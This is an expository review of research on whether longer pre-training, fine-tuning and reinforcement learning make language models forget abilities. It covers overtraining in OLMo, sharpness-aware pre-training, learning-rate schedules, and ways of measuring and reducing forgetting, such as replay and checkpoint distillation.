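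The experiment is useful but indirect evidence in the dispute over stopping early. It shows that changing the training recipe can improve the final model without shortening the run, and that a low pre-training loss is an unreliable guide. But Han and colleagues compared finished models, so they did not show that weight decay preserved an ability that was fading during training. Even their longest runs, at 140 tokens per parameter, fell far short of the median of 1,040 for models between 1 and 10 billion parameters. The best weight decay setting had already dropped from 1.0 to 0.3 between their shorter and longer runs, and they suggest that in heavily overtrained models, a lower loss may matter more than plasticity.

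Stronger weight decay has other drawbacks. Some of the more plastic models lost more of their earlier benchmark performance during fine-tuning, although they also tended to finish with higher scores. In the 2023 experiments on small transformers, L2 regularization protected in-context learning but reduced stored knowledge. Finding a good setting also takes a lot of compute. Each OLMo-2 model with 140 tokens per parameter took two weeks to train on eight processors, and a developer has to fine-tune the result to see whether the setting helped. In *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) list two open problems: how to measure plasticity with less compute, and whether the benefit holds in much larger models.

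### Sixteen passes over reasoning examples

Fine-tuning provides more direct evidence that the recipe can matter more than the number of steps. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the 14-billion-parameter base model of Alibaba's Qwen3 family on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. Another model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. They tracked the trained model's scores in mathematics and in areas the training did not cover, including coding, science and following instructions.

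When Ren and colleagues trained a model on mathematics for eight epochs, several of its other scores first fell and then rose above their starting level. After one epoch, mathematics had improved a great deal, but instruction-following was worse than in the base model. After eight, instruction-following had risen from the base model's 64.2% to 68.9%, coding from 37.5% to 55.1%, and graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3%. Developers who had stopped at the first fall would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost these skills for good.

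Ren and colleagues then tried to make the model overfit, using four schedules:

| Epochs | Peak learning rate | Schedule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00005 | Decaying | Broad gains |
| 16 | 0.00005 | Decaying | Stable or still improving on most tests |
| 16 | 0.00005 | Constant | Late declines on some tests outside mathematics |
| 16 | 0.0001 | Constant | Broad declines, including in mathematics |

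The three longer runs had the same number of steps and the same data, so the number of epochs alone cannot explain the damage. Sixteen epochs did no broad harm with a decaying learning rate. With a constant rate, some scores fell late in the run, and at twice that rate the decline spread to the subject the model was being trained on. Its answers, which had shortened as performance recovered from the early dip, also grew longer again.

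This is good evidence against the idea that long training is harmful in itself, but it does not fully separate the effect of length from the effect of the training recipe. A learning rate that decays smoothly to near zero averages about half its peak, so sixteen epochs on such a schedule have about the same total learning rate as eight at the constant peak rate. The decay may have helped partly by making the later steps too small to change much, which is similar to stopping early. Ren and colleagues also did not try the higher rate with decay, so the test cannot show whether decay would have prevented the worst declines.

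Longer training does not always reverse a decline, either. The smallest model in the family, with 1.7 billion parameters, made only marginal gains or got worse, even late in training. InternLM2.5, a 20-billion-parameter model from another developer, improved at mathematics and coding, but its instruction-following score fell from 51.1% to 46.9% over eight epochs. When Ren and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model on human-written solutions of mixed quality, its coding score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%, and extra training did little to repair such losses. A developer cannot tell from a falling score alone whether it will recover.

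### What a remedy requires

In the same experiments, longer training did not reverse one decline. After training on the long solutions, all three main models complied with harmful requests more often, even as their reasoning improved. The exploratory reasoning in the training examples was a likely cause, because when Ren and colleagues removed it and kept the final solutions, the increase in harmful answers was much smaller. But treating this cause also removed most of the benefit the training was meant to provide. The 14-billion-parameter model scored only 17.0% on a hard mathematics competition, compared with 66.0% after training on the full reasoning.

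Other remedies also depend on knowing what to protect. A developer who mixes old material back into fine-tuning must choose that material. A penalty that holds the weights near their earlier values can slow new learning. Weight decay requires less foresight because a developer can apply it from the start without a particular ability in mind, but it hardly slowed the loss of structural in-context learning. Anand and colleagues needed a test for that ability to find a remedy that worked.

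Developers could easily blame the length of a run for a fault that lies elsewhere in training. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a Spanish-language cybersecurity model with 42 million parameters that can call software tools. When its developers extended pre-training from about 850 million tokens to more than a billion, its score on tool calls after fine-tuning fell to zero, while its general language scores held steady or improved slightly. The developers traced the failure to the fine-tuning mixture rather than the longer pre-training. In that mixture, 314 conversational examples came up about 22 times each per epoch and outweighed the examples of tool use. The evidence is thin, since they ran each version only once. They found the failure because they tested tool calls separately, and the general scores alone would not have revealed it.

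## Do language models lose abilities during pre-training?

A language model can get worse in two ways during pre-training. Its score on a test may fall from one checkpoint to the next, or its scores may keep rising while the model becomes more fragile, so that fine-tuning damages it more than it would have damaged an earlier checkpoint. Researchers have seen both, mostly in small models.

### Falling scores on twelve chosen tasks

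In 2023, Michaelov and Bergen looked for scores that fell during training in the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested each model at eight checkpoints, from 4 billion training tokens to the full 300 billion. They used 12 tasks on which earlier work had found that larger models did worse than smaller ones. Ten had won the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find such tasks, and the other two were versions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model picks true answers over popular misconceptions.

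Memo Trap, one of the prize-winning tasks, instructs the model to write a quotation that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening words, "Absence makes the heart grow". The model passes if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder". A model that has never learned the proverb is unlikely to favor "fonder", but the better a model has learned it, the more likely it is to complete it in the usual way and ignore the instruction.

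Scores fell clearly on five tasks: Memo Trap, both versions of TruthfulQA, a task about judging a bet by its odds instead of its outcome, and a task about breaking a repeated pattern. On these five, larger models' scores fell faster. Four other tasks showed no clear trend, and on the remaining three, only the largest one or two models declined. One of these three was Resisting Correction, in which the model has to copy a sentence without fixing its mistakes. Overall, the eight models got better at this with size and training, but the 12-billion-parameter model got worse late in its run, and its developers would not have learned this from trial runs with smaller models.

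Because Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks that larger models already did poorly on, their results show that scores can fall during pre-training but not how often this happens. They also had only one training run at each size, so some declines may be specific to those runs. However, they point to similar results from the prize's organisers, Ian McKenzie and colleagues, who tracked Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters over 400 billion training tokens. At comparable sizes, those models behaved much like Pythia. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, also began to do worse on three tasks where Pythia had shown no clear trend.

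Overtraining is an unlikely cause of these declines, because the larger Pythia models declined faster despite being trained on fewer tokens per parameter. The largest was trained on 25 tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio, and the smallest on about 4,300. The declines are more consistent with models getting better at predicting ordinary text, including its proverbs and misconceptions. Similarly, in Singh and colleagues' small models, memorised labels displaced the labels in the prompt. Early stopping would then be a poor remedy, because a model stopped before it learned the proverbs would be worse at most other tasks.

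### A better base model that is worse after fine-tuning

Longer pre-training usually improves scores on ordinary benchmarks. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. Its scores on every benchmark they tried kept rising up to 3 trillion tokens, and problems appeared only after fine-tuning.

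The researchers took six checkpoints from the run and fine-tuned each one on the same instruction datasets, including Anthropic-HH, which has about 180,000 example answers from an AI assistant. For every checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates, kept the one with the best instruction-following score, and averaged the results over three fine-tuning runs. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse at following instructions than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. It was only about as good as the checkpoint with 1.5 trillion, even though the base model had improved during the second half of pre-training.

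Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, meaning that beyond some number of tokens, further pre-training makes a model worse after it is later modified. The name overstates the result, since few users would notice a difference of 2 or 3%. But the developers used nearly a quarter of the pre-training compute on the last 700 billion tokens, and this made the assistant slightly worse.

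The damage also depended on the training that followed pre-training. When the researchers taught the model to answer questions about images, longer pre-training kept improving its image scores, but its general skills declined more. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the longest-trained checkpoint scored lower than earlier ones.

A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such effect at up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be less vulnerable, or the run may have been too short to show it. Three trillion tokens is about 3,000 per parameter for the smaller model but only about 430 for the larger one. If this ratio determines when the effect appears, the larger model would reach the same point only after about 21 trillion tokens.

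A formula in *Plasticity Loss in Continual Learning*, a paper from the AI company Zyphra, predicts an earlier start for a related decline. By this formula, a model with 1 billion parameters starts to get worse at learning a new language after 1.8 trillion tokens, which would mean about 9 trillion for a model with 7 billion. Developers already train on that many tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3. But Zyphra fitted the formula to models with at most 314 million parameters, so it may not hold for models this much larger.

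### Adding noise to the weights

The OLMo checkpoints are imperfect evidence because they all come from one run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints had seen more tokens and had a lower learning rate. To separate the two effects, Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. They lowered the learning rate to zero in every run.

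They first damaged these models in the simplest way, by adding random noise to the weights:

θ_noisy = θ + ε

The size of the noise ε depended on a chosen strength and on the layer, but not on how long the model had trained. The researchers then measured perplexity on web text. Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.

Noise of the same strength raised perplexity more in models with more pre-training, which Springer and colleagues call progressive sensitivity. Longer pre-training steadily lowered perplexity in models without noise. Perplexity after noise also fell at first, but it rose once the damage from noise grew faster than this improvement. With stronger noise, the rise began after less pre-training.

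Fine-tuning changes the weights in a more orderly way than noise does, but the results were similar. The learning rate played the role of noise strength, since the weights moved roughly in proportion to it, and the distance hardly depended on how long the model had been pre-trained. At a fixed learning rate, models with longer pre-training lost more of their ability to predict web text. At high enough rates, they also ended up worse at the new task.

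In practice, developers tune the learning rate for each model. If a fragile model can learn the new task with smaller steps, the smaller steps may cancel out its fragility. Springer and colleagues tested this with the 30-million-parameter models, choosing the best rate for each one, and the outcome varied with the dataset:

| Fine-tuning data | Web text after long pre-training | New task after long pre-training |
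|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Worse | No decline |
| Python code | Worse | No decline |
| Film reviews | Worse | No decline |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Worse | Worse |
| Sorting questions by type | No decline | Worse |
| Social common sense | No decline | No decline |

Training on the new task with a learning rate below the best one could protect the older knowledge, but the model then learned less of the task. These small runs all ended at the same learning rate, and fragility still grew with the number of tokens. They are also extreme cases of overtraining, as the longest run of the 30-million-parameter model had about 4,300 tokens per parameter.

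### Why the last things learned are the most expensive

Springer and colleagues also proved that, with enough noise, the U shape must appear in a much simpler network, which multiplies two d × d weight matrices. Training pushes their product towards a fixed target matrix. The target is a sum of d separate patterns, called features, with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d (the target's singular values). If the initial weights are small, the network learns the features one at a time, strongest first.

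Until the network learns feature n, that feature contributes σₙ² to its error, and learning it removes this amount. But a learned feature also lets noise through. Each matrix carries √σₙ of the feature. Noise with variance γ² in one matrix passes through the other and adds dγ²σₙ to the expected error, and since both matrices are noisy, the total is 2dγ²σₙ. Learning feature n therefore changes the loss of the noisy network by at least this much:

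L̃(n) − L̃(n − 1) ≥ (2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ

The two sides are equal in the ideal case, where the network has learned the first n features exactly and nothing of the others. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5 and there are four features, with strengths 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Strength of feature | Error removed by learning it | Damage from noise | Change in noisy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.00 | −3.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
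| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.20 | +0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | +0.06 |

With noise, the loss starts rising at the third feature, the first with a strength below 0.5, so the network does best if training stops after the second. Without noise, the loss keeps falling, from 0.20 after the second feature to 0.04 after the third and zero after the fourth. Learning weak features from noisy data does more harm than good because the benefit of learning a feature shrinks with the square of its strength, while the damage shrinks only in proportion to it. If the noise had three times the variance, it would be best to stop training after the first feature.

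The example also shows that going somewhat past the best point can do much less harm than stopping well before it. The first two features lower the noisy loss by 3.50, and the last two raise it by only 0.10.

A similar argument applies to fine-tuning on a task that uses the same features at different strengths. If the network has not learned a feature in pre-training, fine-tuning leaves it at zero, and the error on the original task stays at σ². If the network has learned it, fine-tuning moves it to the new strength, and the error becomes the square of the difference between the two strengths. For a feature with an original strength of 0.4 and a new strength of 1.0, the error on the original task is 0.16 if the network never learned it and 0.36 if it did. Learning a feature in pre-training therefore leads to a higher error on the original task after fine-tuning when the new task uses the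 feature at more than twice its original strength.

A penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights delays the harm but makes the network worse at the new task. Springer and colleagues call catastrophic overtraining inevitable without such a penalty, but their proof applies only to this linear network, and only if the new task is different enough from the old one. A developer cannot use the proof to determine whether a particular language model and fine-tuning dataset meet that condition.

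### Learning-rate decay and sharp valleys

The theory explains why fragility might grow with training, but not which part of a real training recipe is responsible. Several researchers suspect the learning rate. They picture the loss as the height of a landscape, where each location is one setting of the weights and a trained model sits in a valley. Sharpness is how steeply the ground curves upwards around the model.

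Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, connect sharpness to forgetting with a standard approximation:

rise in pre-training loss ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

Here ‖Δ‖ is the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights, and κ is the curvature of the pre-training loss in that direction. Doubling the curvature doubles the forgetting, and doubling the distance quadruples it. The approximation is reliable only for small changes to the weights. For large changes, Springer and colleagues found losses well above the estimate, while Watts and colleagues usually found losses below it.

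Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with a billion parameters at several learning rates and compared them at the same loss on the new data. Higher rates lowered the models' scores more on six general benchmarks. Doubling the step size moved a model's internal representations about twice as far but lowered the loss by less than twice as much, so larger steps had to change the model more to reach the same loss.

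They explain overtraining by curvature. Large steps overshoot a narrow valley and carry the model out of it, so training at a learning rate η tends to settle where the strongest curvature is about 2/η. Halving the rate lets the model settle in a valley twice as sharp. Since developers lower the learning rate late in pre-training, later checkpoints should be sharper and forget more. The 2/η rule comes from plain gradient descent, and no one has proved that it holds for the more complicated algorithms that train language models.

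Measuring sharpness exactly in a large model takes too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues estimated it by adding slight noise to the weights and measuring how far the model's next-token predictions shifted. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, this estimate closely followed the true value. In five larger models, estimated sharpness rose over pre-training. The developers of two of these models, SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, had held the learning rate constant for most of the run, and sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then climbed steeply. When the researchers fine-tuned a series of SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps each, forgetting also jumped at the point where the learning rate began to fall.

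SmolLM3 had by then seen about 10 trillion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter, which is roughly the ratio at which OLMo-1B already had problems. This is a good reason to doubt that the number of tokens causes the damage by itself, but it does not establish that learning-rate decay causes it, because Hugging Face changed the training data at the same time.

A more direct test failed. Rofin and colleagues continued training two copies of a SmolLM3 checkpoint for 2,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens. They kept the learning rate constant for one copy and lowered it to zero over the second half of the run for the other. Sharpness was similar in both and even seemed to fall slightly. They suspect the run was too short or their different training data disturbed it, and they acknowledge they cannot claim causality.

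Learning-rate decay alone also does not easily explain the fragility of Springer and colleagues' small models. All of them finished with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained longer were more fragile. Longer runs spend more steps at low learning rates, so decay may have contributed, but the number of tokens probably matters too.

### Pre-training for a flatter valley

If sharp valleys make models fragile, developers could train for flatter ones. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, does this directly. Instead of minimising the loss at the current weights, it minimises the worst loss within a small distance ρ of them:

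minimise over θ: the maximum of L(θ + ε) for ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

At each step, the algorithm shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, finds which direction would lower the loss from there, and moves the original weights in that direction. This roughly doubles the compute for each step.

Watts and colleagues compared SAM with AdamW in models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters. They pre-trained the 60-million-parameter models on up to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on code until the SAM and AdamW models had learned it equally well. Loss on text like the pre-training data then rose by 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model. SAM's advantage grew with the length of pre-training.

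Watts and colleagues compared SAM and AdamW models that had the same pre-training loss, and the SAM models forgot less. SAM's benefit therefore does not seem to come only from slower learning, which would have made it an indirect form of early stopping. On three of the five fine-tuning datasets, AdamW models became more fragile once their pre-training loss had fallen to about 3.43, while SAM models kept improving past that level. In these small models, at least, SAM could improve text prediction without making the model more fragile, which stopping an AdamW run early could not have achieved.

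Two simpler changes also reduced forgetting: a higher peak learning rate than the one that gave the best base model, and a shorter learning-rate decay at the end of the run. Decaying the rate over the last 20% of the run gave the lowest pre-training loss, but decaying it over the last 5%, the shortest phase Watts and colleagues tried, left the model least prone to forgetting.

They then tested SAM on a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. To limit the extra compute, they used SAM only for a further 50 billion tokens, while the learning rate was falling. The resulting base model had an average benchmark score of 42.9, compared with 43.2 for the standard recipe. After fine-tuning, it had lost less:

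| Later modification | Reduction in benchmark loss with SAM |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 40% |

SAM did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on a music dataset, and the researchers do not know why. The last row of the table covers quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Quantization involves no new training data, so a conflict between old and new data cannot fully explain the fragility.

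Developers could also leave out learning-rate decay. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) compared a constant rate with three common decay schedules in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They tried many fine-tuning learning rates for each model, so that an unsuitable rate didn't put any model at a disadvantage. The figures below compare the constant rate with the best result from any decay schedule.

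| Model | Validation loss before fine-tuning | Benchmark average before | Benchmark average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | −1.7 points | +0.3 points |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | −0.8 points | +1.1 points |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 points | +0.7 points |

The 8-billion-parameter model without learning-rate decay typically gave the right next token about 12% less probability than the best model with decay, yet it was better after fine-tuning. The gains are small, especially in the first row, but they are all in the same direction. In the 1-billion-parameter models, decay also led to valleys two to three times as sharp. Yano and colleagues compared schedules at equal length, so they did not test whether a constant learning rate would prevent a longer run from doing harm.

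*Experiment 950*, from the open model-building project Marin, provides evidence on the other side. The project trained three 1.4-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. After fine-tuning, the model whose learning rate had stayed high the longest was the worst at following instructions. It averaged 0.57 on the test over four runs, while the other two averaged 0.88 and 1.10. All of these scores are very low, and individual runs varied a great deal.

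Marin's explanation is that a high learning rate makes the weights grow, so it takes bigger updates to change the model's behaviour. In an earlier 8-billion-parameter model, the team had fixed much of a similar problem by raising the fine-tuning learning rate. This may explain why the two results differ, since Yano and colleagues searched for the best rate for each model, while the experiment with three models used one standard recipe. A developer who drops learning-rate decay from pre-training will therefore probably need to retune the next training stage.

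Changes to fine-tuning can reduce the harm from overtraining. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a test on OLMo-1B checkpoints with different amounts of pre-training, in which the researchers switched gradually from general text to instructions. The models still learned to follow instructions well, and overtraining hurt them less than it did with an abrupt switch. Mixing a fixed share of pre-training text into the fine-tuning data also helped.

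### A shorter run or a different schedule

Given these experiments, developers training models with about a billion parameters and thousands of tokens per parameter have good reason to fine-tune a few checkpoints before choosing one. Choosing by tests on the base model alone would have led to the wrong OLMo-1B checkpoint, and to the wrong schedule in all three comparisons by Yano and colleagues.

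These findings give less support to shortening the run as the general remedy. The OLMo-1B checkpoint at 2.3 trillion tokens had a higher learning rate than the final one, which may partly explain why it did better after fine-tuning. A developer who stopped there and then ran the usual decay phase to finish the base model might lose some of the benefit. Changing the last part of the run looks like a better first step, because the model keeps what it learned from the extra tokens. Doing this with SAM lowered OLMo-2-1B's score on base-model benchmarks by 0.3 points. Stronger weight decay, discussed in the previous section, is another candidate. But the clearest evidence that changing the recipe works better than stopping early is the comparison at equal pre-training loss, which used models with at most 150 million parameters.

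The case for either remedy is weaker in larger models. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no harm from longer pre-training within 3 trillion tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter result concerns the schedule rather than the length of the run. An earlier checkpoint is most attractive to someone who fine-tunes another developer's model and cannot change how it was pre-trained. That person can try the OLMo-1B checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens with only one more round of fine-tuning.

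## Do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning erase abilities that averages hide?

Post-training can raise a model's benchmark score even as the model starts failing problems it used to solve. OpenR1-7B, an open reasoning model, scored 56.6% on the competition problems in OlympiadBench, up from 42.5% for its base model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, compared the two models problem by problem. On 9.2% of the benchmark's problems, the base model had succeeded but OpenR1-7B failed. OpenR1-7B must therefore have solved another 23.3% that the base model had failed, but the overall scores showed only the net gain of 14.1 points. Across 13 such models, the share of problems lost this way, averaged over three benchmarks, ranged from 6.1% to 16.0%.

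### Problems solved during training and failed at the end

Li and colleagues also followed training runs of their own. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 mathematics problems, once by fine-tuning on worked solutions and once by reinforcement learning, and saved eight checkpoints from each run. Their temporal forgetting score is the share of a benchmark's questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly but the final one got wrong:

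temporal forgetting score = share ever correct − share correct at the end

| Model and training | Benchmark | Ever correct | Correct at the end | Temporal forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reinforcement learning | MATH-500 | 86.2% | 79.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | OlympiadBench | 58.7% | 39.7% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning | GPQA-Diamond | 81.4% | 25.3% | 56.1% |

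The first and last rows are the ends of the range Li and colleagues report for their three main benchmarks. In their abstract, they describe these figures as shares of the final errors, but by their own definition the figures are shares of all questions.

The highest figure is weak evidence of forgetting. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and the final model's 25.3% is about what guessing would give. A program that guessed at all eight checkpoints would get about 90% of the questions right at least once and 25% right at the end, so its temporal forgetting score would be about 65%.

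Guessing matters much less on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, where the model has to work out an answer. Chance still affects the results, because each checkpoint made only one attempt at each problem. If a problem is borderline for a model, a tiny change in the model's weights can change whether it gets the answer right.

A second experiment gives better evidence that checkpoints really differ. Li and colleagues drew 64 answers to each problem, either all from the final checkpoint or spread evenly over eight checkpoints. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, spreading the answers raised the chance of getting at least one right by more than 19 percentage points. If every checkpoint had the same chance of solving each problem, spreading the answers would have made no difference. But the competition has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to about six of them.

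### Correcting for lucky guesses

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, propose a correction for multiple-choice tests. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. For every k − 1 wrong guesses there should then be one lucky one, so a model with accuracy a gets this share of the questions right by luck:

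lucky share = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

A question looks forgotten by chance if the model guessed it correctly before training and gets it wrong afterwards. If the two guesses are independent, the expected share of such questions is

chance forgetting = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

Harmon and colleagues subtract the share of apparent forgetting expected from chance from the observed share and set any negative result to zero. For two coin-flippers answering yes-or-no questions, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, which equals the apparent forgetting one would see.

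The correction greatly reduces some of the losses that Li and colleagues report. On GPQA-Diamond, OpenR1-7B failed 12.1% of the questions that its base model had answered correctly. Accuracy rose from 29.8% to 41.9%, so chance alone would produce a loss of 13.6%, and the corrected loss is zero. OpenThinker-32B lost 11.1% while its accuracy rose from 43.9% to 59.1%. Chance accounts for 7.6 points of that loss, so the corrected loss is 3.5 points. The correction can also remove too much, because it treats guesses before and after training as unrelated, and a model that doesn't know an answer may well make the same guess both times.

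With this measure, Harmon and colleagues tested nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks:

| Training | Corrected forgetting | Newly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training on code or mathematics | Low to moderate | Few |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, with peaks in culture and factual knowledge | Moderate, mainly in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Similar to instruction tuning | Many in mathematics and logic |
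| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Few |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Varied, with no single explanation | Varied |

Larger models generally forgot less. These results contradict the common expectation that each new training stage erases much of what a model learned before. But they fit Li and colleagues' basic point, since a model that learns to answer many more mathematics questions can lose the ability to answer some culture questions without its average falling.

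Some of the remaining losses may be in how models format their answers rather than in what they know. Harmon and colleagues read individual answers and found that some models trained on code reasoning would not reply with a letter when the options were numbers, and others put their answer inside Python code. The scoring software counted these answers as wrong even when they were correct. Users would still find such a model worse, but a developer could repair it much more easily than restore lost facts.

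### Why reinforcement learning shifts its own data

In reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems, a model may lose what it has learned even though every problem keeps the same chance of coming up. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that the problems the model learns from depend on how good it already is, so the effective training data change as it improves. They call the resulting losses endogenous forgetting because the training process itself causes this change.

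The effect is easiest to see in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two out of eight answers are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights. Once the model has mastered a problem, training on it therefore no longer reinforces the skill, and updates from other problems can gradually weaken it.

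The model can relearn the problem as long as it still solves it sometimes. But when all eight answers are wrong, their advantage is also zero, so the model learns nothing from that attempt. If its chance of success has fallen to 5%, this happens about two times in three. If the chance has fallen to practically zero, the model cannot recover the skill from its own answers.

Mastered problems dropping out of training cannot fully explain the forgetting. In a follow-up to the experiment described below, Shen and colleagues kept the successful answers from groups that were entirely correct, and forgetting was about the same. The answers change over time as well as the problems, because a later model solves the same problem differently.

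### Gains minus losses

To measure forgetting, Shen and colleagues estimate the model's success rate on each test problem at a series of checkpoints. The attained gain is how far the best success rate so far exceeds the starting one, averaged over all problems. The unrecovered loss is how far the current rate has dropped below that best rate, again on average. It follows that

net gain = attained gain − unrecovered loss

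The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B-Base on competition mathematics. The second column gives the results when the model also trained on some of its earlier successes, a remedy called replay.

| | Standard training | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate before | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Attained gain | 28.2 points | 22.1 points |
| Unrecovered loss | 17.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Net gain | 10.7 points | 17.6 points |
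| Success rate after | 34.4% | 41.3% |

With standard training, the unrecovered loss equaled 62% of the gain. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have seen a 10.7-point rise and missed this loss.

Like the temporal forgetting score, these measures can mistake noise for forgetting. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 50% at every checkpoint and the developer samples ten answers each time, the best of eight checkpoints will typically score around 70%, so the model will seem to have lost about 20 points. Shen and colleagues reduce this error by randomly splitting the answers into two halves, choosing the best checkpoint with one half and measuring its success rate with the other. This tends to understate forgetting, so a clearly positive result is good evidence that some occurred.

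### The same answers in a different order

Shen and colleagues then tested whether the changing data cause forgetting. They collected the successful answers that a model produced during reinforcement learning and used them to train two fresh copies of the original model with ordinary fine-tuning. One copy received the answers in their original order and the other received the same answers in random order, with all other settings identical.

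The copy trained on the data in its original order had a larger unrecovered loss than the copy trained on shuffled data in all six combinations of model and subject. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on coding, the loss was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one, and the final success rates were 53.2% and 57.0%, respectively. The original order led to higher peaks on individual problems in all six cases, but in four of them the extra forgetting more than cancelled this advantage.

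Only the order differed, so this is strong evidence that order matters. It doesn't show how much of the forgetting in real reinforcement learning comes from order, because fine-tuning uses only the successful answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones.

Developers can use replay, which means storing the model's old successes and mixing them into later training. They can't shuffle answers the model hasn't written yet. When choosing what to replay, Shen and colleagues favoured problems the model had recently done badly on and avoided repeating the same problem too soon. In reinforcement learning, replay reduced the unrecovered loss of ability in seven of eight combinations of model and subject.

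The eighth was a puzzle in which letters stand for digits. Under standard training, the model had little to forget there because it nearly stopped learning within 150 steps. It no longer produced correct answers to puzzles it had previously solved, so it had nothing to learn from. It finished at 31.8%, compared with 58.6% with replay.

Replay also reduced a conflict between two ways of choosing a checkpoint. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B-Base had a 77.3% chance of getting at least one of 64 answers right on the mathematics problems. Standard training lowered this to 68.8%, even though single answers became more accurate. The original model might therefore be preferable for someone who samples many answers and can check them, but not for someone who wants one good answer. With replay, the chance fell only to 75.5%. Shen and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion parameters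 and expect the mechanism to operate in larger ones too, though perhaps less severely.

### Checkpoints that solve different problems

Models that act as agents, searching or using tools over several steps, show a similar pattern. Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-OPD*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They saved 100 checkpoints over 500 steps of reinforcement learning and tested each on the same held-out questions. The final checkpoint answered 2,808 questions correctly, but 4,553 questions, 62% more, were each answered correctly by at least three checkpoints.

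Requiring three successes removes most flukes, but three out of 100 checkpoints is still a weak requirement. If each checkpoint had an independent 5% chance of answering a question correctly, at least three would do so about 88% of the time. Many of the extra questions may therefore be ones the model could never answer reliably. The comparison shows that the final checkpoint misses many questions that earlier checkpoints sometimes answered, but it doesn't show that the model forgot 1,745 answers.

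Bian and colleagues tried to recover the missing answers by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's predictions. The student was the checkpoint with the best validation score, and the teachers were all the saved checkpoints from the same run. At each stage, the method picked the teacher that solved the most questions the student was failing. The student then learned only from its own failed attempts, and only on questions where the teacher did better. Average accuracy on seven search benchmarks rose by 2.6 to 7.4 points for three models.

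However, in a run with a 4-billion-parameter model and 2,000 validation questions, the student recovered 60 questions but lost 45 others, so its accuracy rose only from 55.25% to 56.0%.

Stopping the same run earlier would not have solved the problem. The checkpoint at step 490 was the most accurate teacher and could answer 57 of the questions that the student still failed. The checkpoint at step 250 was about two points less accurate but could answer 78 of them. Stopping at step 250 would have kept some of those answers but missed others that the model learned later. Such results therefore support saving checkpoints rather than stopping the run early.

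### One ability collapses while the average holds

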